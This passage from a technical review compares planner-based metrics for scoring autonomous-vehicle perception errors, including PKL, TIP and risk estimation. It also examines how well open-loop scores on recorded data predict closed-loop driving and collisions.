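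where $x_{t+\Delta}$ is the position of the ego vehicle, $o^*$ the reference objects up to time $t$, and $\hat o$ the object list. The detector's final score is the average over all frames, and lower is better.

### An example with three squares

Suppose there are only three squares and one time step, two seconds ahead. The ego vehicle travels at 15 m/s. It will be 30 m ahead if it keeps its speed, 25 m ahead if it brakes at 2.5 m/s², and 20 m ahead if it brakes at 5 m/s². On a clear road, the planner gives these squares probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. Then the module reports a phantom car in the lane, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70. The divergence is

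$$0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.10} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.20} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.70} = 1.66 - 0.04 - 0.13 = 1.49$$

If the phantom is parked at the kerb instead, the probabilities might change only slightly, to 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06, giving a divergence of 0.001. Average precision would penalise both phantoms equally.

The reverse error, where the stopped car is real and the module misses it, shows a weakness of PKL. The planner's probabilities are now 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 with the reference data and 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 with the object list, so the divergence is 1.70. A likely crash scores only slightly worse than needless braking because PKL measures how much the plan changes without accounting for the harm the change would do.

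Even so, PKL reflects context that the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) leaves out. When Philion and colleagues deleted five cars from each scene, PKL was worse if the cars were close or fast, while NDS stayed roughly the same. They also used PKL to find the best and worst moments in the output of MEGVII, then a leading lidar detector. In the worst, a phantom directly in front of the ego vehicle made a lorry appear to roll backwards. In the best, MEGVII detected several phantom pedestrians, but the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light and they made no difference to its plan.

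### What PKL assumes about other road users

Philion and colleagues started from a broader quantity, the change in everyone's movements when the ego vehicle's perception is imperfect. To make it computable, they assumed that all road users choose their movements for the next few seconds using only what they observe at the start. Under this assumption nobody reacts to anybody else, so the terms for the other road users cancel, leaving only the term for the ego vehicle's plan.

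This assumption removes some of the danger, such as the rear-end collision that braking for a phantom might cause. It can also exaggerate an error, because a real planner gets a new object list several times a second and can release the brakes as soon as a phantom disappears. Kaul and colleagues also note that replanning can compensate for errors.

The network also predicts each time step independently. At a junction, it may assign equal probability to left and right turns at every step, but it cannot represent that a vehicle already turning left will continue left.

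### Did people agree with PKL?

Philion and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, which of two sets of perception errors in the same two-second scene was more dangerous. The researchers made each set by adding random errors to the position, size and heading of the reference boxes, dropping each object with 5% probability, and adding exactly one phantom object per frame. They used only pairs that PKL and NDS ranked in opposite order. In 79% of 730 responses, covering 75 scenes, the workers chose the set that PKL ranked as worse.

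That figure covers only disagreements, so it isn't the overall rate at which PKL matches human judgement. Both sets in a pair also came from the same noise settings, so their NDS values were probably close, which made NDS easy to beat. Some workers may have misunderstood the task. A few commented sensibly that a missed car was "off to the side", but others wrote that the car had run into an object, as if the boxes showed real events. The study is fair evidence that PKL reflects an ordinary person's sense of which errors look dangerous, but it did not test whether those errors lead to worse driving.

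### Scoring the nuScenes submissions again

*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) computed PKL for every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge. The team included creators of nuScenes and two of PKL's three inventors.

PKL needs a definite list of objects, so a confidence cut-off was chosen for each class, using the one with the best F1 score. For MEGVII's car detections, that cut-off was 0.3 or close to it. Lowering it to 0.1 let in more phantom objects and raised MEGVII's median PKL from 0.77 to 1.35. Raising it to 0.9 removed real cars and increased the median to 2.61. A PKL value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off used.

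Across all submissions, the rank correlation between PKL and mean average precision (mAP) was 0.93, where 1 means that both rank the submissions identically. Among competitive submissions, those with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47. The overall correlation is high largely because a detector that finds almost nothing does badly on any measure. A company choosing a detector would compare only good ones, whose mAP ranking poorly predicts their PKL ranking.

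The low correlation does not show that PKL ranks the submissions better. Submissions with similar scores can swap ranks because of small random differences, and the learned planner's errors could cause some of the disagreement. To find out which ranking is better, someone would have to compare both with actual driving.

The results for rain and night are harder to reconcile with mAP:

| Detector | PKL, all scenes | PKL, rain | PKL, night | mAP, all scenes | mAP, rain | mAP, night |
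|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEGVII | 0.77 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| MonoDIS | 1.79 | 2.52 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Noah | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

At night, mAP fell for all three detectors while PKL improved. The camera-based MonoDIS had an mAP of just 0.08 at night, but its PKL was better than its overall score. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. Their other results fit this explanation. MEGVII's PKL was 0.20 in frames with at most 10 objects and 1.82 in frames with 81 to 90. It was 0.13 when the ego vehicle stood still and 1.35 when it moved at up to 2 m/s.

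PKL thus depends on both the quality of the object list and the difficulty of the scene. A tester can use it to compare two detectors on the same frames, but not to decide whether one detector works better by day or by night. The good night scores are also not evidence of safety. Guo and colleagues used the median over frames to limit the influence of outliers, but this also limits the influence of a dangerous error that occurs in only a few frames, such as missing the only pedestrian to cross an empty road.

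PKL also got worse at junctions, by 0.06 for Noah and 0.18 for MonoDIS, although mAP hardly changed. This may partly reflect the planner's own uncertainty, since it has no information about the route and cannot predict whether the vehicle will turn. Guo and colleagues propose giving the planner the route and the objects' past movements.

### Weighting errors by the planner's sensitivity

In *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) object that PKL relies on a specific neural planner. If the score drops, a team can't tell whether the detector or the planner is responsible, and most real vehicles use other types of planner.

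Ivanovic and Pavone replace the planner with a cost function, which assigns a penalty to every possible movement of the vehicle. Many planners search for the movement with the lowest penalty. Their penalty grows as the vehicle departs from its lane, stays far from its goal, steers or accelerates hard, or comes close to other road users. They chose the weights of these terms to reproduce human driving in 128 nuScenes scenes.

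The gradient of the cost function shows how quickly the penalty changes when an object moves slightly. A steep gradient means that the plan is sensitive to that object's position, so an error there should count for more. For $N$ road users, the weighted metric is

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} f(g_a)\,e_a$$

where $e_a$ is the ordinary error for road user $a$, $g_a$ the size of the gradient, and $f$ a weight that grows with it.

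Ivanovic and Pavone illustrate this with a head-on encounter and two forecasts of the other vehicle's path. Both forecasts are equally far from the true path, but the first veers into the ego vehicle's path and the second veers away from it. The sensitivities are 0.90 for the first and 0.21 for the second, and the first gets a 25% higher error.

For object detection, the metric instead divides the maximum matching distance by $1 + g_a$. With a maximum of 2 m and a sensitivity of 1, a reported object must be within 1 m of the real one to count as a match. This rule lowered MEGVII's average precision for cars, so some of its position errors involved cars that mattered to the plan.

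A gradient is only reliable for small errors. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) gives an example in which the penalty for being at distance $d$ from an object is $1/d$. If an object at 1 m appears at 0.9 m, the gradient method estimates a change in penalty of 0.100, and the actual change is 0.111. If an object at 2 m appears at 2.5 m, the method estimates 0.125, but the actual change is 0.100. The method ranks the two errors in the wrong order. Missing an object entirely changes the penalty much more than either error, because the object's whole contribution disappears.

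### When an error leaves the plan unchanged

Li and Yang, who work at the automated driving company QCraft, also criticise PKL for looking only at the planner's output. They model the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, a score that combines safety, comfort, traffic rules and progress. Its preference for the best action $a^*$ over an alternative $a$ is

$$m(a^*, a) = E[U(s, a^*)] - E[U(s, a)]$$

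where $U$ is the utility, $s$ the state of the surroundings, and $E$ the average over the states that the planner considers possible. The planner switches to the alternative only if this preference becomes negative.

In their example, a vehicle 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road, and a traffic cone stands somewhere on a line across it. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the cone is within 1 m of the vehicle's centre line, and 0 otherwise. Stopping always has a utility of −5. The cone is really 2 to 3 m to the left, so driving on is better by 5.

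If the module places the cone 1 to 2 m to the left, the preference is still 5 because the vehicle would still pass it. Li and Yang call such an error planning-invariant. If the module places the cone 0 to 1 m to the left, the preference becomes −5 and the vehicle stops unnecessarily, so the error has a planning-critical part.

Li and Yang separate the two parts by treating the error as a vector, the difference between the perceived and true probability distributions of the cone's position. The planning-critical part points along the difference in utility between the two actions, and the planning-invariant part is perpendicular to it. In the second case, one third of the vector's squared length is planning-critical. The rest reflects details that don't affect the choice, such as exactly where in the vehicle's path the cone appears to be.

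Their metric, called TIP after the paper's title, is the largest loss of preference for the right action:

$$TIP = \min_a \bigl[\,m_{\text{perceived}}(a^*, a) - m_{\text{true}}(a^*, a)\,\bigr]$$

The score is zero for a harmless error and negative otherwise. Unlike a comparison of plans, it registers errors that almost change the decision. Suppose the module gives a 49% probability that the cone is in the way. Driving on now has an expected utility of −4.9, compared with −5 for stopping. The vehicle still drives on, but the advantage of driving on has shrunk from 5 to 0.1, and a slightly higher probability would make the vehicle brake.

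One of Li and Yang's test scenes had a phantom car on each side of the ego vehicle. The vehicle kept going straight, so PKL was only 0.25, while TIP was −61.7. In another scene, a phantom appeared in front of a vehicle that was already moving slowly and braking gently. The planned path barely changed, and PKL was 0.8. But the planned braking had a jerk of 76 m/s³, compared with a usual comfort limit of about 1 m/s³, and TIP was −115. The two metrics have different scales, so only their rankings of the scenes can be meaningfully compared.

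The effect of a missed object can stay hidden in the same way. A vehicle at a red light stays still whether or not the module has detected a pedestrian on the crossing, and the plans differ only when the light turns green. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, describe a related case in which two objects each justify hard braking. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the plan, so a tester who deletes objects one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Their method avoids this error by keeping every object that would justify the current braking by itself.

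TIP can also overstate an error. Suppose driving straight has a utility of −1 and swerving left has −100, because a car is parked on the left. If the module misses that car, the utility of swerving might rise to −3. The preference for driving straight then falls from 99 to 2, for a TIP of −97, although driving straight still has the higher utility. A low score can therefore mean that the vehicle has lost a safety margin it didn't need on that occasion.

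The scores also depend on how the vehicle drives. Li and Yang removed a stationary obstacle from the object list of a vehicle travelling at 14 m/s. For a comfort-oriented planner that needed about 30 m to stop, TIP rated a miss at 30 m as the worst, because timely detection would only just have prevented the collision. At 20 or 25 m the vehicle would have crashed anyway. PKL rated the closest miss as the worst. TIP correctly identified the avoidable crash, but detection at 20 m would still have cut the impact speed from 14 m/s to about 9 m/s, which could decide whether someone survives.

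Ten human drivers judged pairs of scenes with real detector errors on which the metrics disagreed. They agreed with TIP rather than PKL in 61% of cases, and with TIP rather than NDS in 82%. The advantage over PKL is modest, and the comparison, like the Mechanical Turk study, measured opinions about danger.

### Estimating the risk of the current plan

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different situation, in which a moving vehicle has already detected a possible perception error. For example, its radar might pick up an obstacle that its camera misses. The vehicle can't make an emergency stop after every such conflict, so it has to determine whether a given conflict endangers its current plan.

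Their method builds a second, "plausible" scene that contains the missing obstacle. A prediction network then generates many possible futures for each scene, given the vehicle's plan, and a cost function rates the danger of each future. If $A$ is the cost in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in the plausible one, the relative scenario risk is

$$R = \Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

This is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous when the perceived scene looks safe. The threshold $\theta$ is the cost below which most futures in the perceived scene fall, for instance 90% of them, so it adapts to the traffic.

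The two costs are related because most of the scene is the same in both, but the vehicle can only sample them separately. Antonante and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on $R$ that holds however the costs are related. If the cost stays below $\theta$ in 90% of the perceived futures but only 5% of the plausible ones, then $R$ is at least 1 − 0.05/0.90, or 94%, before a correction for the limited number of samples. In their experiments, the alarm went off when the bound exceeded 90%.

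The test used 100 simulated scenarios with deliberate perception failures, and 24 of the scenarios ended in a collision. At its best setting, the method raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones. The first alarm came a mean of 4.7 s and a median of 3.0 s before the collision. Two simpler methods, one of which assumed that both vehicles would try to collide, caught about as many collisions, but roughly three quarters of their alarms were false.

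These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers told it which failure had occurred. They also created the plausible scene by adding small random errors, such as 0.2 m in position, to the true scene. A real monitor would have to infer both the failure and the plausible scene from conflicting sensor data.

A tester with recordings is in a better position because reference data can serve as the plausible scene. The score would then measure how dangerous a plan based on the object list would be in the real scene. Unlike PKL, it would include how others might respond to the plan. It would measure phantoms poorly, because a phantom raises the cost only in the perceived scene, so needless braking gets a low relative risk.

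### Choosing the planner

All these scores depend on a planner or a substitute for one, and the choice can reverse the result. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) ran the same camera-based detector on small and large versions of each image and recorded whether the larger image led to a better decision. Across their main tests, when the larger image affected the decision, it made it worse in 34% to 62% of cases. In one set of braking tests, this was usually because the detector reported a phantom object in the larger image, which made the vehicle brake.

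A simple braking controller and the learned planner behind PKL received the same detections. The larger image affected both in 79 frames, and in 40 of those it helped one and harmed the other. On the nuPlan dataset, the change affected the safety of the plan in 45 of 1,440 situations for the planner PDM-Closed, which compares several candidate paths, but in only 5 for the car-following Intelligent Driver Model.

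Pham Cong and Ho then tested whether PKL and TIP could identify the frames in which the larger image helped most. They used the larger image only in the fifth of frames that each score ranked highest, and calculated the share of the greatest possible improvement this achieved:

| Score used for ranking | PKL's planner, compared with its own plan from reference data | PKL's planner, compared with the recorded drive | Braking controller |
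|---|---|---|---|
| PKL | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| TIP | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Detection errors weighted by risk | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random choice | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

PKL does very well in the first column, but there the same network produces both the score and the plan. Its share falls by more than half when the human driver's actions are the standard. For the braking controller, a detection score without a planner did better than either metric. This result is less certain because the test used the detected objects' true positions. When the researchers estimated positions from the camera image, the risk-weighted score fell to 0.23 and PKL reached 0.29. They did not settle whether improving single decisions leads to better closed-loop driving.

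The main options for scoring recorded errors are the planner the product will use, a learned stand-in such as PKL's network, and a formal rule, and each misses different errors.

**The product's own planner** gives the most relevant score, because it shows what this vehicle would do with this object list. However, the score misses errors that the current planner tolerates but the next version may not. The planner's own faults also affect the score. The planner that Li and Yang used drove 111 miles between human interventions in road tests, so it was well tested but far from faultless. They recommend verifying the planner first and comparing scores only when the same planner produced them.

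After each planner update, the team must run both the reference data and the object lists through the new version, since the plan produced from either may change. It can reuse the recordings and the detector's output. To track progress in perception, the team must also rescore the previous perception software with the new planner. It should reconsider any pass mark as well.

**A learned stand-in** keeps scores comparable over time, and a perception supplier can use it without access to a customer's planner. It hides errors that would affect the real planner but don't affect the stand-in. It can also behave oddly in situations unlike its training data. Guo and colleagues surrounded the ego vehicle with phantom cars 3 m away and found that PKL was worse with 10 phantoms than with 30, perhaps because the network no longer planned to move. Li and Yang noticed that the same network sometimes plans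 to reverse, which makes errors behind the vehicle seem important. When the product's planner changes, the old scores remain valid as scores of the stand-in, but the team must check again that the two planners respond to similar errors. If the stand-in is retrained, the team has to rescore everything.

**A formal rule** is the easiest to inspect. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the RSS safe distances to mark zones where an object could lead to a collision, and penalises a module for missing objects there. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) applies simple geometric conditions to the reported boxes and needs no access to a planner. Tanaka and colleagues' fixed half-metre margin is another such rule. These rules don't show how the vehicle would actually respond, so they miss errors that make a planner hesitate or swerve without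 violating the rule. A new planner doesn't change the scores as long as it obeys the rule and has the same reaction time and braking limits. If either changes, the team only has to recalculate the scores.

Recent work also offers a way to see what a planner update has changed. Philion and colleagues placed phantoms at every point of a grid and mapped where the phantoms changed the plan. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues do something similar while the vehicle is driving, to decide which parts of the camera image to examine more closely. For their braking controller, the sensitive area is a corridor ahead of the vehicle, as long as the vehicle's stopping distance. The corridor gets shorter once the vehicle is slowing down and disappears during hard braking, because the controller cannot brake any harder. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies the idea to uncertain objects by estimating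 how much a planner's cost would fall if the uncertainty were resolved.

A team could draw such maps for the old and the new planner and re-examine the recorded errors wherever the maps differ. This would be a quick first check, not a substitute for a full rescoring. The maps are based on one hypothetical object at a time, with a fixed size and speed, so they can miss errors that matter only in combination.

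## Whether scores from recorded data predict how the system drives

PKL and TIP were compared with people's opinions about which errors looked dangerous. To find out whether a score predicts how a vehicle drives, a tester has to run the same vehicle with several detectors in turn and compare its driving with their scores.

### Sixteen detectors in the same simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, ran this test in the CARLA simulator. They trained eight kinds of lidar detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave them 16 detectors. Each detector fed the same tracker, which passed an object to PlanT, a neural network planner, only after tracking it for four consecutive frames. The simulator supplied the ego vehicle's lane and the state of the traffic lights, so only the detector varied.

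The researchers tested every detector by driving 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic, spread over six towns. They recorded the driving score and the number of collisions, then correlated both with five scores for the detectors. Two of these scores are planner-based and measure how far PlanT's path moves, either on average or at the end point, when PlanT plans from the detected objects instead of the true ones.

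| Score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average distance between paths (planner-based) | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Distance between end points (planner-based) | 0.703 | 0.653 |

A value of 1 means that the detectors lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. The table leaves out the signs because a good detector has a high NDS but few collisions.

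All five scores predicted driving fairly well, and the two standard module scores did best. The planner-based scores did worse even though they used the same planner that drove the car, which should have given them an advantage. This is the strongest evidence against replacing module scores with planner-based ones.

The best choice of score also depends on what the tester wants to predict. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They suggest that many collisions happen when the detector misses something directly in front of the vehicle. The weighting also favours defensive vehicles, which complete less of the route.

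### How much sixteen detectors can show

The gaps between the scores are small for a sample of 16. To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation $r$, a tester can convert it to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a roughly normal distribution with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. For $n$ = 16 the standard error is 0.277, so the interval extends 1.96 × 0.277 = 0.544 on each side of $z$.

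For NDS, $r$ = 0.852 gives $z$ = 1.263 with an interval from 0.720 to 1.807, which converts back to correlations from 0.62 to 0.95. For the better planner-based measure, $r$ = 0.784 gives $z$ = 1.056 with an interval from 0.512 to 1.599, which converts back to correlations from 0.47 to 0.92.

The overlap between the intervals is only a rough guide, because both correlations come from the same detectors. If a detector did well on its routes by chance, both correlations would shift together, so the difference between them is less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest. A test that allows for this requires the correlation between the two scores. Even if that correlation were 0.95, the difference between 0.852 and 0.784 would not be significant at the 5% level. The larger difference for collisions, between 0.907 and 0.770, would be significant if the two scores correlated at 0.9. The evidence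 for NDS is therefore stronger for collisions than for the driving score.

These calculations treat the 16 detectors as independent, but the detectors are eight designs, each at two stages of training. If each pair carried no more information than a single detector, the interval for 0.852 would widen to between 0.37 and 0.97.

The half-trained detectors probably also raise the correlation by widening the range of quality. A company usually chooses between good detectors with similar scores. If their NDS values were spread half as widely and the scatter in driving stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.85 to about 0.63. The reanalysis of the nuScenes submissions also found a much weaker correlation between PKL and mean average precision among competitive detectors than among all detectors.

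Schreier and colleagues computed each detector's scores from logs of 36 drives made with that detector, whereas testers usually run every detector on the same recording of a human driver. The logs therefore included the positions that the detector's errors had led to and the moments before its crashes. Bad driving could also have lowered a score, for instance if the vehicle got stuck against another car with its lidar partly blocked. Scores from drives made without the detector might be worse at predicting how the system drives with it.

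All the results come from one planner and one simulator, and the researchers warn that another planner might rely on different properties of the objects. They also measured the distance between paths instead of PKL, which compares the probabilities of many possible positions. The distance is the same whether a path shifts one metre towards a parked car or one metre away from it. The study is a reason to be cautious about planner-based metrics in general, but it does not show how well PKL or TIP would have done.

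### Networks that steer from camera images

Scores from recorded data predict driving less well for networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. These networks produce no object list to score, so testers usually measure how much their steering differs from a recorded driver's.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 such networks with different designs, training methods and amounts of data. In CARLA, the networks only steered, while an expert program set the throttle and brakes. The researchers compared each network's error on recorded data with its success rate over 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data. They left out the half of the networks with the worst errors, which makes a high correlation harder to obtain than in the detector study.

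With the usual setup of a single forward camera and the average squared steering error, the correlation was only 0.39. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included deliberate disturbances from which the expert had to recover, and to 0.77 when they included footage from cameras pointing 30 degrees to each side. The extra data showed how a network responds when the car is not where a good driver would have put it, which soon happens when the network is driving.

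Changing the measure of error also helped. Without the extra data, the correlation with driving performance was 0.61 for average absolute error, 0.65 for a measure that only checks whether the network steers left, right or straight, and 0.64 for the share of frames in which the error exceeds a fixed fraction of the true angle. Weighting errors by speed brought no further improvement, although a steering mistake has more effect on a faster car.

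Codevilla and colleagues also tested whether error on recorded data helps developers choose between training options. For each of six training decisions in each of two towns, they checked whether the option with the lowest error drove best. The option with the lowest squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases, and the option with the smallest share of large relative errors drove best in 10. Picking at random would have been right in 4 or 5.

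Measures of driving do not fully agree with each other either. In the same experiments, the average share of the trip that a network completed had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance it drove between infractions, so no open-loop score could predict both perfectly.

### Weighting errors by uncertainty

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison under harder conditions. They tested 82 variants of a network that controls both steering and speed, on the same 36-route benchmark that Schreier and colleagues used. The measure based on left, right and straight had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score, and the share of large relative errors had a correlation of 0.56. Both correlations are lower than in the earlier study, but part of the drop may come from the driving score, which, unlike the earlier study's measure,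 also counts partial progress and infractions.

Their remedy is to give more weight to errors in frames where the network is unsure. They run the network several times on the same frame, each time with a random part of it switched off, and calculate the variance $u_i$ of the answers. The score is

$$UWE = \sum_t \beta_t\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\,L_t(a_i, \hat a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the driver's action in frame $i$, $\hat a_i$ the network's, and $N$ the number of frames. $L_t$ is an ordinary error measure, such as the absolute error, with weight $\beta_t$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the variance counts. With $\gamma$ = 1, an error in a frame with a variance of 4 counts four times as much as an equal error in a frame with a variance of 1. Most recorded driving is uneventful, and the weighting emphasises the rare moments that the network finds difficult.

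The correlation with the driving score rose to 0.69, which is 0.08 above the best earlier measure. It reached 0.80 when Aich and colleagues instead estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks. However, they optimised the weights $\beta_t$, and a score with adjustable settings may fit one group of networks better than another. Some of the 82 variants were also the same network driving with 10 to 30% of its connections switched off, which might favour a score that measures sensitivity to switched-off connections.

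On small physical cars, the uncertainty weighting gave the highest correlations in short staged tests with traffic lights and crossing objects, but the plain error in steering and throttle predicted the driving score better on longer outdoor routes. If a network has never learned to recognise an overturned lorry, all its runs may treat the road as clear, and this confident error then gets little weight.

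### Newer end-to-end systems

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for recent end-to-end systems on the Bench2Drive benchmark. For seven systems, the rank correlation between driving score and distance from the human driver's path was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected, since a smaller distance should mean better driving, but seven systems are too few to distinguish a strong relationship from none.

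NAVSIM's score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. Its collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component, a range too narrow to distinguish them well. SafeDrive, which had the best collision score, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to penalties for driving too slowly, but they also say the protocol behind these results reports speed separately from the driving score, so the cause is uncertain.

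*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark of simulated driving built from real traffic, shows a similar pattern with five systems. The system with the largest path error also drove worst, but the one with the smallest error did not drive best. Open-loop scores seem better at identifying bad systems than at ranking good ones.

### Passing the open-loop test and leaving the lane

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) examined whether open-loop tests predict failure in a particular drive, using two steering networks in 50 simulated scenarios. A network passed the open-loop test if its steering error averaged less than 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two tests disagreed in 44% of scenarios for one network and 34% for the other. In every disagreement, the network passed the open-loop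 test but failed the closed-loop test.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), a larger study by the same team, covered three networks and 90 scenarios. The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane's centre was below 0.5 for all three networks.

| Network | Passed open-loop | Of these, failed when driving | Failed open-loop | Of these, failed when driving |
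|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

Failing the open-loop test reliably predicted failure in closed loop, which followed in 74 of 76 cases. Passing it predicted very little, since across the three networks 77% of the drives that had passed still failed, compared with 83% of all drives.

The researchers then looked for conditions, such as road shape or weather, under which the open-loop result would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the tests would agree was right 71% of the time.

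They attribute the missed failures to small errors that add up. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the lane's centre. For example, if the front wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase point 0.5° too far to the left and nothing corrects them, the car is 1.5 m off course after about 30 m. If the error instead alternates rapidly between 0.5° left and 0.5° right, the car stays almost on course, even though the average absolute error is the same.

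Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, suspected that the averaging method had hidden many of the errors. In an average, a long stretch of good driving can outweigh a few bad seconds before the car leaves the road. The simulator's autopilot, which supplied the correct steering angles, had also followed a different path from the network, and the images from their drives differed.

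They repeated the experiment with two of the network designs on a small remote-controlled car and in a simulation of it. When a drive failed, they measured the steering error only over the last three seconds before the car left the track. To find the correct steering angle for each image, they searched the human driver's recordings for the most similar view of the same part of the track.

When Stocco and colleagues averaged over the whole drive in simulation, as in the original study, the open-loop test missed 11 of 18 failures for one network and 9 of 18 for the other. With the three-second window, it missed two and none, and the open-loop and closed-loop results agreed in 94% of cases for the first network and 100% for the second. On the physical car, agreement was 83% for one network and 81% or 86% for the other (the paper's table and text differ). Most disagreements on the car were false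 alarms, some of them because the network drove differently from the human, such as by turning into a bend slightly earlier.

The replication shows that the errors behind a failure are usually large enough to see if the tester looks at the right few seconds. But the researchers chose those seconds knowing when the car had left the track, and they used images from the failed drive itself. A recording of a human driving safely has no failure to count back from, and it may lack the images that would have led to one. The method is useful for tracing the cause of a known failure, but the result does not show that open-loop testing can predict new ones.

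### Ranking detectors and predicting failures

The detector study and the steering studies partly ask different questions. A correlation across detectors measures whether the ones with better scores drive better on average. If scores and driving both follow a normal distribution, the probability that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen detectors also drives better is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

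This is 82% for NDS ($r$ = 0.852) and 79% for the better planner-based measure. Either measure would be useful for choosing a detector, and the difference between them would rarely matter. Neither percentage is the probability that a detector will avoid a crash.

The better of two detectors can still have a fault that could cause a fatal crash. Suppose detector A misses 2% of a million annotated boxes and detector B misses 4%, so a vehicle that relies on A probably drives better in ordinary traffic. If 20 of A's misses occur in consecutive frames of an overturned lorry, they lower its recall by only 0.002 percentage points, but the vehicle would hit the lorry.

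Any score that sums up a whole recording in one number, even a better average, can hide a short failure among stretches of ordinary driving. The driving results can also miss rare failures. The 36 routes total about 54 km, which takes less than three hours at an average of 20 km/h. If a detector caused a crash once in 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing one in that time would be about 0.3%. A correlation based on those drives reflects the frequent failures of imperfect detectors in dense simulated traffic and gives almost no information about rare ones.

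### When an open-loop score is enough

An open-loop score is enough to reject a clearly bad detector and to shorten a long list of candidates, which can save a lot of computing time. In the study by Schreier and colleagues, computing the scores took about four minutes per detector, while driving the 36 routes took three days per detector on one graphics card. At that rate, driving all 16 detectors would take 48 days. Once the recordings exist, scoring all 16 takes about an hour, and driving only the best four would then take 12 days.

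The score is more trustworthy when the candidates share a design and a planner. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across designs. The recordings should also include views from positions the vehicle reaches through its own mistakes. If collisions are the main concern, distance-weighted average precision is a sensible first choice, along with a separate check that the vehicle still makes progress.

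Candidates with nearly equal scores on recorded data need a closed-loop comparison, and one run of each may not be enough to tell them apart. According to Wang and colleagues, the driving score of a single system in CARLA can vary by about five points between runs. Changes that affect how the vehicle recovers from errors or interacts with other road users also need closed-loop tests, because open-loop evaluation cannot measure either, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Guan and colleagues recommend supporting any claim about driving quality with at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react.

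A team can check whether its open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving by recording the score of every version it later drives in closed loop, then comparing how the two tests rank the versions. If the rankings often differ, the score is not suitable for choosing between versions. The team should repeat this check after a major planner update, because the correlation may not hold for the new planner.

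An open-loop average is not enough to show that the vehicle is safe. To look for dangerous failures, a tester should examine the worst few seconds of each recording separately, even for the detector with the best average, and reproduce the errors in a closed-loop simulation to see whether the vehicle crashes.

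## Injecting perception errors into closed-loop simulation

A tester can find out whether a misperception causes a crash by feeding it to the planner in a simulator, without simulating any sensors. The simulator has the true position, size and speed of every object. At each time step, a small program deletes, moves or adds objects in this true scene and passes the altered object list to the planner. The planner's commands move the simulated vehicle, and the program then alters the resulting scene. The test covers everything after the perception module, but the tester has to choose which errors to inject.

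### Choosing the errors by hand

Engineers have long tested computers by fault injection. They deliberately cause a fault, for example by exposing a chip to radiation, and observe how the rest of the system responds. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) injected errors into the object lists of simulated vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights while other traffic drove across their path. They ran 8,695 simulations with correct object lists and 9,661 with errors of six kinds. Missed objects, a blind region, phantom objects, late reports and an angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A linear drift reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly raise those odds.

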